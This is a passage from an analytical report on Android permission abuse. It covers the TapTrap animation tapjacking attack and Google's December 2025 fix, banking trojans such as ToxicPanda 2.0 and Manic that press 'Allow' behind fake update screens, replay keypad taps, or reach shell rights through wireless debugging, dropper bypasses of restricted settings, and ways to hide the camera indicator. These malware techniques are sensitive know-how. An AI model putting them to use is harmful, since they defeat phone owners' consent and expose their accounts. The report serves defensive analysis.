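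That exception concerns a fading window above the target, while in TapTrap the fading window is the target. But the attack undercut the same assumption, that an animation is too brief to do much harm. ScienceBlog reports that the researchers found a flaw that let animations run for up to twice the intended limit, and that Google declined to fix it, saying it did not affect the platform's security.

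Android already had a stricter rule for one narrow case. When an app embeds another app's screen without that app's trust, Android Open Source Project code drops all input to the embedded screen while an animation is running. This rule did not cover permission prompts that open in the usual way.

### Who could fall for it, and who could be a target

Twenty people played the bug game in the user study, and each failed to notice at least one variant of the attack. Beer and colleagues obtained various permissions unnoticed this way, including access to the camera. A sample of 20 is too small to show how often the attack would succeed with the general public.

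The researchers also searched 99,705 Google Play apps for any already using the attack. Beer, Squarcina and colleagues (2025) report in *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* that they found 61 different animations that ran longer than Android's intended limit, and 28 apps with at least one animation that scored as suspicious. They found no evidence that any app was exploiting TapTrap. The search covered only Google Play, so it can't rule out use by malware from elsewhere.

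The second finding was that 76.3% of apps could be victims, meaning they had at least one screen that a malicious app could open and attack in this way. These apps did not necessarily all have a button worth attacking. The figure matters little for permission prompts, because an attacker can target them whichever other apps are on the phone.

By July 2025, Chrome, Firefox and GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, had fixed the vulnerability, but Google had not fixed it in Android itself. The researchers had shown that the attack worked on Android 15. In the meantime, they advised people to install apps only from trustworthy sources, watch for the camera and microphone icons and, as a precaution, turn off animations in the accessibility settings. Turning off animations was better advice than watching for the icons, because the camera icon appears only once an app is already using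 the camera.

### The December 2025 fix

Google published its fix in the December 2025 security bulletin. The Android Open Source Project (2025) lists two relevant vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-48621 and CVE-2025-48639, both rated high severity and patched for Android 13 to 16. MITRE's catalogue entry, *CVE-2025-48639* (2025), describes a fault in the code that handles transitions between screens, which could lead a user to grant permissions to an app unknowingly. Neither the bulletin nor the entry names TapTrap, but the patches address its mechanism.

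The main change, *When an opaque window has alpha < 0.5, don't let it receive touches* (Wu, 2025), stops a window that its app has declared opaque from receiving touches while its opacity is below one half. Wu reasons that such a window is probably in the middle of a fade or some other visual effect. The researchers had similarly proposed blocking touches during low-opacity transitions. They had also suggested limiting how far an animation can zoom in on a screen, but Wu doesn't mention this in either change.

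A second change, Wu's *Cut max duration for default transition to 1500*, halved the maximum length of these animations, which leaves an attacker less time. Wu gave tapjacking as a reason. The shorter limit is a useful backup because the new touch rule applies only to windows that are declared opaque.

The fix has lasted so far. Google later withdrew several other patches from the December bulletin, mostly because they were incomplete, but these two were still in it after the March 2026 revision. OSV's *ASB-A-266433089* (2025), an entry in an open vulnerability database, was updated in September 2026 and still lists the same two changes for each version from Android 13 to 16. GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, published the closest related flaw on record in September 2025, before the fix. That flaw is a way to get around touch filtering through a transition on Android 14 and 15.

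Google notifies phone makers at least a month before it publishes a bulletin, but Malwarebytes' *Google patches 107 Android flaws, including two being actively exploited* notes that this doesn't mean that every device gets the update right away. Users can check their phone's settings for the security patch level, and a date of 1 December 2025 or later means that the phone has both changes. The bulletin offers no patch for Android 12, the version that introduced untrusted-touch blocking.

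## Accessibility services that answer permission prompts behind a fake screen

In tapjacking, an attacker can disguise a permission prompt or make it almost transparent, but the user still has to tap it. A malicious accessibility service can press "Allow" on a genuine prompt itself while the user sees a fake screen.

Tapjacking defences do little to stop this attack, because most of them check how a touch reached its target. Injected taps did not set the obscured-touch flag in the *Cloak and Dagger* tests, and untrusted-touch blocking exempts accessibility overlays. The December 2025 fix for TapTrap doesn't help either, because the prompt in this attack is fully opaque and works normally.

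### From the lure to the hidden grant

The attacker first needs to persuade the user to turn on the malware's accessibility service. *Android Bankers* (2026), a report by the mobile security company Zimperium, describes the lures of several banking trojans, which pose as harmless apps and steal from people's accounts. RecruitRat came from fake recruitment sites that presented the app as part of a job application. SaferRat came from sites that promised free access to paid streaming services. Astrinox, also known as Mirax, imitated a service called HireX. Zimperium could not establish how a fourth family, Massiv, reached its victims. *Analysis of cifrat*, by Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, traces another trojan to a phishing email and a fake Booking.com page that demanded a security update.

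The victim often downloads a dropper, an app that unpacks the real malware and installs it in a way that avoids Android's checks on apps from outside the store. SaferRat's dropper looked like a Google Play update. CERT Polska examined a dropper that installed a second app labelled "Google Play Services", a name few people would question in a list of accessibility services.

After the user turns on the accessibility service, the malware may not need them to approve anything else. According to Zimperium, the malware then typically shows a cover screen that doesn't respond to touch, which the company calls a "blindfold". Behind this screen, the malware grants itself other permissions, such as access to contacts and text messages.

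Android still opens each prompt as usual. The service reads the prompt as a screen reader would, finds the button and presses it. It can do this by having Android perform the button's click action, which needs no screen coordinates, or by injecting a gesture at the button's position. Android's engineers have had to restrict these two methods separately.

Finding the right button takes some work, since phone makers change the layout of system screens and the wording depends on the phone's language. Red Sky Alliance's *ToxicPanda*, which reproduces Zimperium's August 2026 analysis of the trojan ToxicPanda 2.0, describes a command that recognises permission dialogs on many makers' phones by the text of their buttons, in several languages. The command also answers prompts about battery saving, so that the phone doesn't shut the malware down in the background.

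Manic, a mix of banking trojan and spyware, lets its operator obtain more access with a single command. According to ThreatFabric's *Manic* (2026), the command goes through the screens for ordinary permissions, notification access, access to all files, drawing overlays and exemption from battery limits. The *Cloak and Dagger* attacks started with the overlay permission, whereas Manic obtains it along with the others.

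Malware was granting itself permissions automatically before these families appeared. Wagner (2020) describes the Banker.BR trojan, which pressed "Allow" faster than a person could react. Speed may be enough for a few simple prompts, but a cover screen gives the malware more time for settings that take several steps. It also hides the actions of a person controlling the phone remotely.

### Update screens and fake lock screens

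A fake update screen is a good cover because people expect updates to take a while and have good reason not to interrupt them, whereas a blank screen might lead the user to restart the phone. Astrinox and Massiv display a full-screen "Android Update" graphic while they change settings or approve payments underneath. Some samples of ToxicPanda 2.0 contain similar pages. Manic's operator can use a black screen, a fake screen or an update screen during a remote-control session.

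ThreatFabric also reports that some of Manic's overlays hide permission prompts. The company doesn't specify the window type, but an accessibility overlay would explain this, since permission prompts hide ordinary overlays but not accessibility ones. If so, the malware uses its accessibility access both to draw a window over the prompt and to inject the tap that answers it.

All four families in Zimperium's April report also imitate Android's lock screen to capture the user's PIN or pattern. ToxicPanda 2.0 does the same, and Manic's developers added a fake lock screen in July 2026. These lock screens are imitations, unlike the permission prompts the malware hides, which are genuine.

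The stolen PIN makes other protections easier to defeat. Zimperium notes that attackers can use it to authorise changes to biometric settings, such as the fingerprints that unlock the phone. Manic can try a stored PIN or pattern at the lock screen, which may let an operator into a phone that nobody is using. The operator would then have less need of a cover screen, because the owner might not be looking.

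### Real taps, copied and replayed

Manic can also steal a banking PIN without showing a fake page. When the victim opens a targeted app with a numeric keypad, the malware places an overlay over only the keys. Kaspersky's *No internet?* describes this overlay as invisible, so the victim sees the bank's own keypad and taps it as usual.

Each tap lands on the overlay. Manic records the position, briefly stops intercepting touches and has its accessibility service repeat the tap at the same place. The bank's app receives the correct digit, and the login continues.

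An overlay can capture a tap or let it through, but not both, a limit that *Cloak and Dagger* ran into. Manic gets around it by capturing the user's tap and then replaying it. ToxicPanda 2.0 also captures PINs with a transparent overlay in banking apps, but Red Sky Alliance's account doesn't mention a replay.

In this attack, every tap that reaches the bank's app is injected, but each reproduces a choice the user made by touching the screen. If the app refused all injected taps, it would interrupt the login, but only after Manic had begun recording the PIN. It would also prevent blind customers from using the keypad through a screen reader.

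### Developer access without permission prompts

ToxicPanda 2.0 can also obtain permissions without opening the prompts. It uses wireless debugging, a feature introduced in Android 11 that lets developers control a phone from a computer over Wi-Fi. To connect the two, the developer reads a six-digit code from the phone and enters it on the computer. The code keeps out anyone on the same network who can't see the phone's screen.

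An accessibility service can read the screen, so the code doesn't protect against it. The malware turns on the developer features with injected taps, reads the code from the dialog, and connects to the phone's own debugging service as a developer's computer would.

The connection gives the malware the rights of the "shell" user, a system account for developers with more privileges than an ordinary app. Infosecurity Magazine's *Updated ToxicPanda Variant Targets 140+ Banking and Crypto Apps* quotes Zimperium's finding that the malware uses these rights to bypass consent prompts and grant itself broad permissions. ThaiCERT's *RedHook Android Malware Uses Wireless ADB to Control Infected Devices* describes another malware family, RedHook, using the same method.

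No permission prompt appears during this attack, so blocking every injected tap on prompts would not stop it. Android would have to intervene earlier, while the malware is operating the developer settings or reading the code.

Bradley Smith of the security company BeyondTrust told Infosecurity Magazine that ToxicPanda 2.0 "does not break Android, it operates Android", and argued that there is no patch for a feature working as designed. The first point is a fair summary, but the second goes a little too far, because Google could change the design. Google already lets app makers hide passwords from most accessibility services, and it could hide the pairing code in the same way.

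### Targeted apps and infected phones

The large numbers in reports about this malware are usually counts of targeted apps. The four families Zimperium reported together target more than 800 apps; RecruitRat targets over 700 of these and Massiv 78. ToxicPanda 2.0 has fake pages for 349 financial apps in 16 countries, and its PIN theft covers more than 140. Manic monitors 169 mostly Ukrainian apps, including banking, messaging, browser and email apps.

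These figures count the apps the malware is prepared to target, not the people who installed it or lost money. The first ToxicPanda targeted only 16 banking apps, but CyberMaterial's *New ToxicPanda Malware Targets Android* (2024) reports that it infected over 1,500 devices. The new version's list is more than twenty times as long, but we can't tell from that whether it has reached more phones.

TRACE, a threat research team, found that the earlier versions had infected many phones from cheaper ranges, such as Samsung's A series and Xiaomi's Redmi, as well as some top models, including the recent Galaxy S23.

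For the current families, the evidence comes mainly from samples and from the sites or servers that distribute them:

| Family | What analysts found in the malware | Evidence of real-world distribution | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecruitRat | Fake login pages for over 700 apps, a fake lock screen and an invisible app icon | Fake recruitment sites | Number of infected phones and losses |
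| SaferRat | Fake login pages loaded from a server, keystroke theft and resistance to removal | Fake streaming sites | Number of infected phones and losses |
| Astrinox | Fake update and lock screens | A fake HireX site offering an Android app | Number of infected phones and losses |
| Massiv | Fake update and lock screens, and login pages for 78 apps | Zimperium found no distribution site | How it spreads, how many phones it infected and losses |
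| cifrat | Remote gestures, screen streaming and camera access | A phishing email and a fake Booking.com page | Whether it presses "Allow" itself, and how many people it affected |
| ToxicPanda 2.0 | Automatic answers to permission prompts and a route to developer access | Samples on Amazon's cloud storage | Number of phones this version infected and losses |
| Manic | Hidden permission prompts, automated permission requests and keypad replay | ThreatFabric reports active distribution | Number of infected phones and losses |

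No entry in the second column records what happened on a particular victim's phone. Zimperium captured and decrypted network traffic while analysing the malware, which is stronger evidence than code alone because it shows functions running. The company also says attackers' control panels can manage thousands of infected phones, but that figure is the panels' capacity, not a count of infected phones.

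CERT Polska unpacked one sample of the cifrat malware through several hidden stages and could not confidently match it to a known family. The final program can open Android's dialog for sharing the screen, and it starts streaming once somebody approves. It can also perform gestures on an operator's orders, so it could approve the dialog covertly, but the analysis doesn't establish whether the malware or the victim gives the approval.

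Xu, Yao and colleagues write in *DVa* (2024) that earlier work on accessibility malware concentrated on detecting it and neglected to give users evidence of past abuse. Their system runs and analyses malware samples to work out which victims they target and how they abuse accessibility. This can help an investigator know where to look, but counting victims would still require data from infected phones or from banks.

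### When a screen reader presses "Allow"

Suppose a blind user tries to start a call in a video-calling app. The screen reader reads the camera prompt aloud, and the user moves to "Allow" and gives the command to press it. The screen reader then makes the same system call that malware would, so the call itself doesn't show that the user heard the prompt and made a decision.

Refusing every press from an accessibility service would stop malware from answering prompts. It would also prevent a screen reader user from granting camera access without switching it off or asking a sighted person for help.

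Android could instead require a finger to touch the screen shortly before the press. That might suit many screen-reader users, but it would exclude people who operate their phones by voice or with an external switch. A malicious service could also wait for the user to touch its cover screen before pressing. Manic already does something similar, pairing each injected tap on a banking keypad with a real one.

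A ban on covering the prompt would also cause problems, because some services need a full-screen window to interpret the user's touches. Android could exempt transparent windows, but some blind people keep the screen black for privacy, and this looks the same as a black screen that hides an attack.

In 2021 the security research company SRLabs wrote that it knew of no countermeasure within Android that would prevent abuse while keeping accessibility features usable. Google has since tried to separate services by purpose. According to Esper, this began with Android 12, which let a service declare itself an accessibility tool. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* limits that declaration to services designed to help people with disabilities, such as screen readers, and excludes apps that use accessibility for general automation.

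Android 14 then let app makers mark parts of the screen as sensitive. Manuel and Clifford (2025), in *Enhancing Android security*, explain that a service without the declaration can neither read these parts nor interact with them, while declared tools keep working. This is a reasonable compromise, but it checks what sort of service pressed the button rather than who decided to press it. Android still couldn't tell a blind user's decision from a dishonest service's if both services had made the declaration.

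### Whether permission prompts refuse injected taps

Google does not appear to document whether Android's own permission prompts use this protection. Android's source code suggests that they do, at least on recent versions, but this inference depends on several code changes made for different reasons.

In *Don't allow tapjacking permissioncontroller* (2020), Severson turned on touch filtering for the permission prompt and the permission pages in the settings. According to a comment in the code, phone makers must not override this. At the time, touch filtering defended only against overlays.

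Touch filtering later also began to stop accessibility services from interacting with anything that uses it, unless they have declared themselves accessibility tools. Norman edited a description of this rule in *Don't default accessibilityDataPrivate when the window is FLAG_SECURE*, as part of the rules for sensitive content. Manuel and Clifford confirm it in their guidance for app makers and present it as extra protection that requires no new work. If the permission prompt still uses the filter, it should have gained the same protection.

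Accessibility services could still inject gestures. Norman's change, *Stop non-tool A11yServices from injecting gestures onto sensitive views*, made Android label each injected gesture according to whether it came from a declared tool. Sensitive parts of the screen then discard gestures from other services. In Norman's test on the Security & Privacy settings page, a swipe from a declared tool worked, but the same swipe from an undeclared service did nothing. Google put the change behind a feature flag, a switch that lets it turn new code on separately. The Android Open Source Project's records show that the flag was added to a staging build, but don't identify the first public version to use it.

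Together, the changes imply that a current permission prompt blocks presses from undeclared services and accepts them from declared tools. This inference assumes that the prompt still has its touch filter and that both restrictions are active. A prompt that blocked every accessibility service would contradict Norman's stated aim of letting declared tools reach all content, including sensitive content.

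The malware of 2026 does not necessarily contradict the inference, although ToxicPanda 2.0 has a working command for pressing "Allow". The command may succeed only on older versions of Android, or the malware's service may falsely declare itself an accessibility tool. The published analysis gives neither the Android version on which the command worked nor the service's declaration. CERT Polska's report on cifrat reproduces the line that points to the accessibility service's configuration file, but not the file's contents, where the declaration would be.

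A false declaration would be easy to write, so the protection depends on catching it. Manuel and Clifford state that Google Play rejects apps that make one and that the Play Protect scanner blocks them on users' phones. An app from a fake recruitment site doesn't go through Google Play's review. Play Protect may still block it, but some malware tries to disable or obstruct the scanner. Manic has a command that tries to turn Play Protect off through the settings. ToxicPanda 2.0 asks for permission to run a VPN, which routes the phone's internet traffic, and uses it to cut off Google Play before installing its main payload. According to ThaiCERT's *ToxicPanda 2.0 Malware Uses VPN Permissions to Block Google Play* (2026), this could interfere with Play Protect's communications.

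Google can also keep undeclared services from running, as Advanced Protection now does for certain apps, according to Malwarebytes' *Google cracks down on Android apps abusing accessibility* (2026). For phones without that mode, a small experiment could establish how the prompt behaves. It would repeat Norman's test on a camera prompt in each supported version of Android, using two services that differ only in their declaration. The test should cover both click actions and injected gestures, because malware could still press "Allow" if the prompt blocked only one of them.

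## Restricting which apps can gain accessibility access

Malware can press "Allow" behind a cover screen only after the user has turned on its accessibility service, so Android tries to keep some apps from gaining that access. Since Android 13, restricted settings have limited access based on where an app came from, while Google Play's rules and Android 17's Advanced Protection limit it based on what the app is for.

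### What Android 13 blocked

Before Android 13, a user could turn on the accessibility service of any installed app after reading a warning that the app would get "full control" of the device. App makers could add their own explanation of the service's purpose, but nothing guaranteed that it was true. *Android 13's New Sideloading Restriction Makes it Harder for Malware* (Rahman, 2026), an article that dates back to the Android 13 preview, explains that Android 13 greys out a restricted app's service in the settings. Tapping it opens a dialog with the message "For your security, this setting is currently unavailable."

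The block soon covered notification access too, which lets an app read other apps' notifications, including one-time codes from banks. Kaspersky's *Restricted Settings in Android 13 and 14* states that Google did not publish a list of the restricted permissions, so Kaspersky had to rely on independent publications for developers.

Android 13 had no list of legitimate app stores, so it used the installation method to infer an app's source. Stores usually use session-based installation, in which the store manages the process itself. Browsers, email apps and messaging apps usually hand a downloaded file to Android's built-in installer. Android 13 restricted only apps installed the second way. Google told Esper, the device-management company Rahman wrote for, that it did not want to affect apps from stores, including stores that users install themselves, such as F-Droid.

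Some apps that aren't stores, such as the file manager Files by Google, also use session-based installation. Android 13 therefore let the installing app label a file as downloaded or already on the phone, and either label triggered the block too.

A user could lift the block for one app, but only after the dialog had appeared. The app's information page then offered "Allow restricted settings" in a three-dot menu, and the user had to authenticate. The dialog in the preview did not mention this option. Lifting the block let the user turn on the accessibility service but did not turn it on automatically.

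### Android 15 and enhanced confirmation mode

Android 15 extended restricted settings to more permissions. Android Authority's *Android 15 cracks down on sideloaded apps even harder to protect users* (2024) lists them from Google's compatibility rules for phone makers, and the Android 17 rules have the same list:

- accessibility access
- notification access
- device administrator
- display over other apps
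- usage access, which shows an app what other apps the user opens
- the roles of default phone app and default SMS app
- the permission to read and send text messages

The overlay permission is an important addition, because the *Cloak and Dagger* attacks used it to trick people into granting accessibility access.

The Android 17 rules also limit how phone makers can weaken the block. According to the Android Open Source Project, the block must be on by default, and the user must confirm each app separately on that app's information page. The rules strongly recommend against a switch that turns the block off for all apps. They also recommend that makers check a longer list of permissions, including access to all files and permission to install other apps.

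The other change was to how Android decides which apps to restrict. Enhanced confirmation mode uses a file preloaded on the phone that can list trusted apps and trusted installers. According to a comment in the Android Open Source Project code, the mode works very differently depending on whether the file lists any installers.

If the system configuration file names no trusted installers, Android restricts an app only if its installer has labelled it as coming from an untrustworthy source. Preinstalled apps and apps the file names as trusted are exempt. If the file names at least one trusted installer, Android restricts every app unless the file names the app itself, or the app came from a trusted or preinstalled installer that marked the app's source as trustworthy.

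### Does most abuse come from outside stores?

The case for restricting accessibility access by an app's source depends on three assumptions. The first is that most accessibility abuse comes from apps installed outside app stores, since the block doesn't apply to store apps. The second is that Android reliably records where each app came from, since malware could otherwise be treated as a store app. The third is that attackers can't talk users through bypassing the block.

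The malware in Zimperium's April 2026 report fits the first premise, since the known lures were fake recruitment and streaming sites. An older trojan, FluBot, also fits, since it texted people links to an app that imitated FedEx. This pattern is to be expected because criminals who distribute a file from a website do not have to get it through a store's review.

However, none of these sources measures what share of malicious accessibility services came from outside app stores. Android Authority calls sideloading (installing apps from outside a store) a common route for malware but gives no figures. A collection of cases can't establish the share either, because analysts who study phishing sites will naturally find malware that spreads through them.

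Kaspersky notes that malware still turns up in official app stores, and Google approved Fratantonio and colleagues' test app within hours. Apps from official stores are probably safer than those from other sources, but restricted settings offer no protection against a malicious app from Google Play.

### How droppers imitate a store

Malware was bypassing Android's restricted settings early on. The restriction blocks accessibility access for an app downloaded from a website, but that app can act as a dropper and install a second app by the method that stores use. Android 13 and 14 treat the second app as if it had come from a store, so the user can turn on its accessibility service without being blocked. Kaspersky concluded that the restriction would stop only old malware, because newer malware already used this bypass.

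Android can identify the method used to install an app, but any app can use the same method to install another, so the method is poor evidence that the installer is a trustworthy store.

Android Authority's *Android 15 may make it even harder for sideloaded apps* (2024) predicted that enhanced confirmation mode would close this loophole by checking the installer against the preloaded list. Yet in April 2026 Zimperium reported that modern banking trojans still shared the strategy of using session-based installation to bypass Android's restrictions on sideloading and accessibility. The evidence is uneven across the four families, since RecruitRat and SaferRat both used a dropper but the Massiv samples contained none.

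The two accounts can be reconciled by looking at what each version of the rule does with the same three apps:

| Version of the rule | App downloaded in a browser | App from an independent store such as F-Droid | App installed by a dropper that imitates a store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android 13 and 14 | Restricted | Not restricted | Not restricted |
| Enhanced confirmation mode with no installers listed | Restricted | Not restricted | Not restricted, unless the dropper labels it untrustworthy |
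| Enhanced confirmation mode with installers listed | Restricted | Restricted, unless the phone's file names the store or the app | Restricted |

Android 15 therefore closes the loophole only on phones whose file lists at least one installer. If the list is empty, the decision still depends on how the installing app labels the new app, and a dropper has no reason to label its own malware untrustworthy. Android Authority found that the list was empty in the first Android 15 beta. In September 2024 the site wrote that Google did not seem to have deployed enhanced confirmation mode yet, and that apps from session-based installers remained exempt.

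The compatibility rules don't appear to require a list either. Even for Android 17, they define the covered apps by the two labels, one for downloaded files and one for files already on the phone. A phone maker could follow that definition and still leave the bypass open.

A simpler explanation for Zimperium's finding could be that the victims had Android 13 or 14. Its report does not state which Android versions the droppers worked on. Researchers could settle the question by reading the file on phones now on sale and installing a harmless accessibility app on each by both methods.

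A list of trusted installers would stop the dropper but would also restrict apps from any independent store left off it. Google has been planning a scheme to certify third-party stores. According to Android Authority, a "Registered App Store" in Android 17 is a third-party store that Google has certified as legitimate. The trusted list could be drawn from these stores, though Google would then decide which ones count.

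Android could also intervene one step earlier, when the dropper asks for permission to install other apps. The Android 17 rules include that permission only in the longer, recommended list. In August 2026, Android Authority reported that a beta of a later Android 17 release let users grant the permission for a single occasion. This limit keeps a browser from holding the permission for years after one download, but it does less against a dropper, which may need only one installation.

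### Coaching users past the block

Even if Android identifies an app's source correctly, the user can lift the block. Kaspersky published the steps for readers who need them for a legitimate app, and a fake recruitment site could publish them too. Authentication doesn't help much, because the person holding the phone is its owner. People may also follow such steps without noticing their effect, as Fratantonio and colleagues found with their fake tutorial.

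A scammer on the phone can apply more pressure than a web page. *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) describes callers who threaten people with financial ruin, legal trouble or harm to a relative, and then talk them through each security warning. Forsythe, who manages app safety for Android at Google, cites a survey in which 57% of adults had experienced a scam in the past year, with worldwide losses of $442 billion. Those figures cover scams of every kind, so they don't measure how often a caller coaches someone into granting accessibility access.

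Android 16 stops users from granting accessibility access to an app during a call with someone who is not in their contacts. This prevents a scammer from guiding the victim through the steps as they carry them out. But the limit ends with the call, so a scammer could explain the steps, ask the victim to hang up and follow them, and call back later.

Google's next measure applies at installation. Under its developer verification programme, Android checks whether an app comes from a developer whose identity is known. The Android 17 rules leave phone makers free to include such a check, but if they do, it must run for every new app and every update. Google announced in March 2026 that people who still want apps from unverified developers would have an "advanced flow", planned for August. It has five steps:

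1. The user turns on developer mode in the system settings.
2. The user confirms that nobody is coaching them to turn off their protection.
3. The phone restarts, which cuts off calls and remote access, and the user authenticates again.
4. After waiting one day, the user confirms the change with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.
5. The user can install apps from unverified developers, either for seven days or indefinitely. A warning still appears for each app.

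The coaching check is probably the weakest of these steps, since a caller can tell the victim what to answer. The restart and the wait don't depend on an honest answer. The restart breaks the connection, and the wait gives the victim a day to calm down or talk to someone. Forsythe's post includes no test of how many victims would change their minds, and a scam that develops over weeks could easily continue after a day's delay.

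Users also go through the flow only once, so someone who chose the indefinite option a year ago would see just a warning if a scammer called today. An app from a verified developer would not require the flow, even if the developer is dishonest. The compatibility rules also exempt apps installed through Android's developer tools. ToxicPanda 2.0 has used those tools, though only after gaining accessibility access.

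Restricted settings may still block a victim who completes the flow from turning on the app's accessibility service. This helps only if the app's source is recorded correctly, so the problem with droppers applies here too.

### Google Play's rules on purpose

Google first tried to limit accessibility services by purpose in 2017. It told developers to explain how their service helped people with disabilities or remove it, and threatened to take apps off Google Play. Many developers objected that their apps made good use of the functions, and Android Police (2017) reported that Google had paused the ban. heise's *Android 17* notes that Google does not seem to have enforced the threat since.

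Google adopted a more moderate policy in 2021. XDA Developers' *Google is trying to limit what apps can use an Accessibility Service* explains that by then Google could recommend alternatives for many features that had relied on accessibility. Google Play still allowed accessibility services for other purposes but divided them into two groups.

An app declared as an accessibility tool carries a label called isAccessibilityTool. Its developer must tell Google which disabilities the app serves and who its users are, and submit a video of the service in use. Google also expects the app's store description to make its purpose obvious. A voice assistant for the general public doesn't qualify, even if it helps some people with motor impairments. Password managers, antivirus apps and launchers (apps that replace the home screen) don't qualify either.

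Apps without the label have to tell users what data they collect through accessibility and how they will use it. The explanation must appear in the app during normal use, separately from other privacy notices, and the user must actively agree. The developer's video has to show what happens both when the user accepts and when the user refuses.

Google (2025) has since tightened its rules on automation, announcing that from 28 January 2026 its policy would explicitly bar apps from using accessibility access to plan and carry out actions autonomously. It argued that such apps can change settings without permission, get around privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge. Apps may still follow fixed rules written by a person, such as "if this happens, do that". The policy exempts labelled accessibility tools but not general-purpose phone agents.

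### What the label controls on the phone

Android itself now uses the isAccessibilityTool label in several ways. Since Android 12, it has reminded users about certain accessibility services 24 hours after they turn them on. Rahman points out that the reminder may come too late to stop malware that acts quickly.

The label also determines which services can read or press the parts of an app marked as sensitive. Android 14 introduced this protection, but it covers only what app makers choose to mark. A bank that marks its password field but forgets its payment button leaves the button exposed, unless touch filtering already protects it.

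While Advanced Protection is on, Android 17 withdraws accessibility access from every app not labeled as an accessibility tool, rather than leaving the decision to app makers. The user cannot grant access again until the mode is turned off.

Android Authority found the rule in an early test version in February and tried it with dynamicSpot, an app that shows notifications in a floating pop-up around the camera (*Android's Advanced Protection Mode now targets your favorite customization, automation apps*, 2026). In March, the site repeated the test on a Pixel 9a and could not turn on the app's accessibility service (*Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps*). On a Pixel 10 Pro with Android 16, the same app still worked with Advanced Protection on.

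The rule appears to have reached the final release. Google's *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) lists it among the changes in Android 17. When the new version came out on 16 June, Chau's *Check out what's new in Android 17* (2026) mentioned only an "enhanced Advanced Protection mode", but Help Net Security's *What’s new in Android 17* covered the accessibility rule. Android Authority ran its hands-on tests on preview versions, so they would be worth repeating on the final release.

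The release went to Pixel phones first, and other makers' phones are due to get it during 2026. The rule protects only people who have turned on Advanced Protection. For everyone else, an app without the label can still get accessibility access.

### Who checks the label

The Hacker News describes the exempt apps as "verified" accessibility tools, and Google Play's policy uses the same word. Google's announcement of the Android 17 rule describes them only as "labeled" accessibility tools. A labeled app isn't necessarily verified, because a trojan from a phishing site can carry the label without going through Google Play's review. Android Authority observed in 2024 that Android itself relied mostly on apps' own declarations.

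To guard against false labels, the Android 12 reminder exempted a service only if it had the label and came from a trusted store. The published descriptions of the Advanced Protection rule mention only the label.

Advanced Protection partly offsets the risk of false labels by also blocking installation from unknown sources and requiring Play Protect scanning. A new app with a false label would have to come through a permitted source and get past the scanner. A falsely labelled app already on the phone is harder to stop because the installation block comes too late. In practice, judging apps by purpose still depends on knowing where they came from.

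Scammers can still coach users into turning off Advanced Protection. According to heise, the message that explains the block includes a way to do so. Users can't exempt a single app, so anyone who gives in loses all of the mode's protections. That should make some people hesitate, but it also makes a successful scam more damaging.

Google is adding checks on how apps behave, which work even if an app is mislabelled or comes from an unknown source. It planned to introduce two protections in the second half of 2026. The first is a set of warnings about apps that use accessibility to keep nearly invisible content on the screen, which could trick people into actions they didn't intend. The second, on Android 17, monitors apps for known patterns of accessibility abuse and can receive new rules as attacks change. These protections can catch an app that passed every earlier check, but only after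 it has gained access and started to misbehave.

### Automation, assistive apps and open platforms

Developers of automation apps have a fair complaint about these rules. The automation app Tasker and Smart Launcher use accessibility access for functions that Android doesn't otherwise offer them. The password manager Bitwarden uses it to find the fields in a login form. None of these apps meets Google's definition of an accessibility tool, but that doesn't make them malicious.

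CommonsWare's *AccessibilityServices, Play Store Bans, and API Design* (2017) argued during the first dispute that designers should separate functions with privacy and security risks from other functions. Accessibility access combines many abilities in one grant, so an app that needs to find a text field gets much the same access as one that needs to operate the whole phone. With narrower permissions, for example, Google could have stopped Bitwarden from injecting taps and still let it find text fields.

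Google has partly accepted this point by offering purpose-built alternatives and encouraging developers to use them. It also allows non-assistive services on Google Play and applies the full block only in Advanced Protection, which is optional. This seems a reasonable compromise for most users, but someone at high risk of attack may have to choose between Advanced Protection and a password manager feature that also helps protect them.

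The rules can also affect disabled people, even though they exempt accessibility tools. Suppose someone with a motor impairment depends on a switch-control app that a small developer distributes from a website. On a new phone, Android greys out the service, and the person has to find a three-dot menu to unblock it on a device they can't easily operate without the app. Google responds that users can lift the block and that apps from stores are unaffected. This helps, though the person may need someone else's help to lift the block.

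The definition of an accessibility tool is based on an app's main purpose, so it can also exclude apps that some people need because of a disability. For example, a general voice assistant loses its accessibility access under Advanced Protection because it was designed for everybody, even if a disabled user relies on it.

Supporters of open platforms worry about Google making these decisions, because it runs the largest Android app store and benefits if apps from elsewhere become harder to use. Android Authority raised this suspicion in 2024, given Google's many legal battles. In the company's defence, it noted that malware often arrives through sideloading and that the restrictions did not apply to third-party stores that used Android's installation method for stores.

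Developer verification raised similar concerns because it can require independent developers to identify themselves to distribute an app outside Google Play. Forsythe acknowledges that power users want to take "educated risks" and presents the advanced flow as the way to do so. Google also planned accounts that would let students and hobbyists share an app with up to 20 devices without a government ID or a fee. Such an account might suit someone who builds an assistive app for a few people, but not an anonymous developer with thousands of users.

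The exemption for third-party stores is the stronger part of Android Authority's defence of Google, but droppers exploit it. If Google closes the bypass with a list of trusted installers, independent stores will need to be on it to keep the exemption. Open-platform advocates will then care as much about how Google chooses the installers, and whether a rejected store can appeal, as about the security benefit.

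## Hiding, camouflaging and suppressing system indicators

Once a malicious app has got past the restrictions on accessibility access and granted itself the camera, the green dot may be the owner's only sign that something is wrong. Beer and colleagues relied on that sign when they advised people to watch for the camera icon until Google fixed TapTrap. But a system indicator can fail in four ways:

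- Another window covers it.
- Nothing covers it, but it blends in with similar shapes around it.
- Android begins to show it and withdraws it before any of it is visible.
- Android never begins to show it, because someone has changed a setting or because the news that the camera is on never reaches the program that draws the dot.

A defence against one of these attacks may not work against the others. For instance, putting the indicator dot at the top of the Z-order stops other windows from covering it but doesn't make it easier to recognise.

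### Covering the dot

Choe and colleagues used a black bar, drawn as an accessibility overlay, to hide the indicator dot on a Galaxy S22 in all ten third-party camera apps they tried. A few of those apps had a white background, so a user might have noticed the bar, even without noticing that the dot was missing.

According to the researchers, the fault affected every phone on One UI 4.1, a Samsung version of Android 12, until Samsung released One UI 4.1.1. On the Pixel 3 and Pixel 6, the bar couldn't cover the green dot, but it did hide the camera icon that appears before it. The icon is self-explanatory, unlike the dot, so without it a user who has never learned what the dot means has to tap the dot to find out.

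### A green battery beside a green dot

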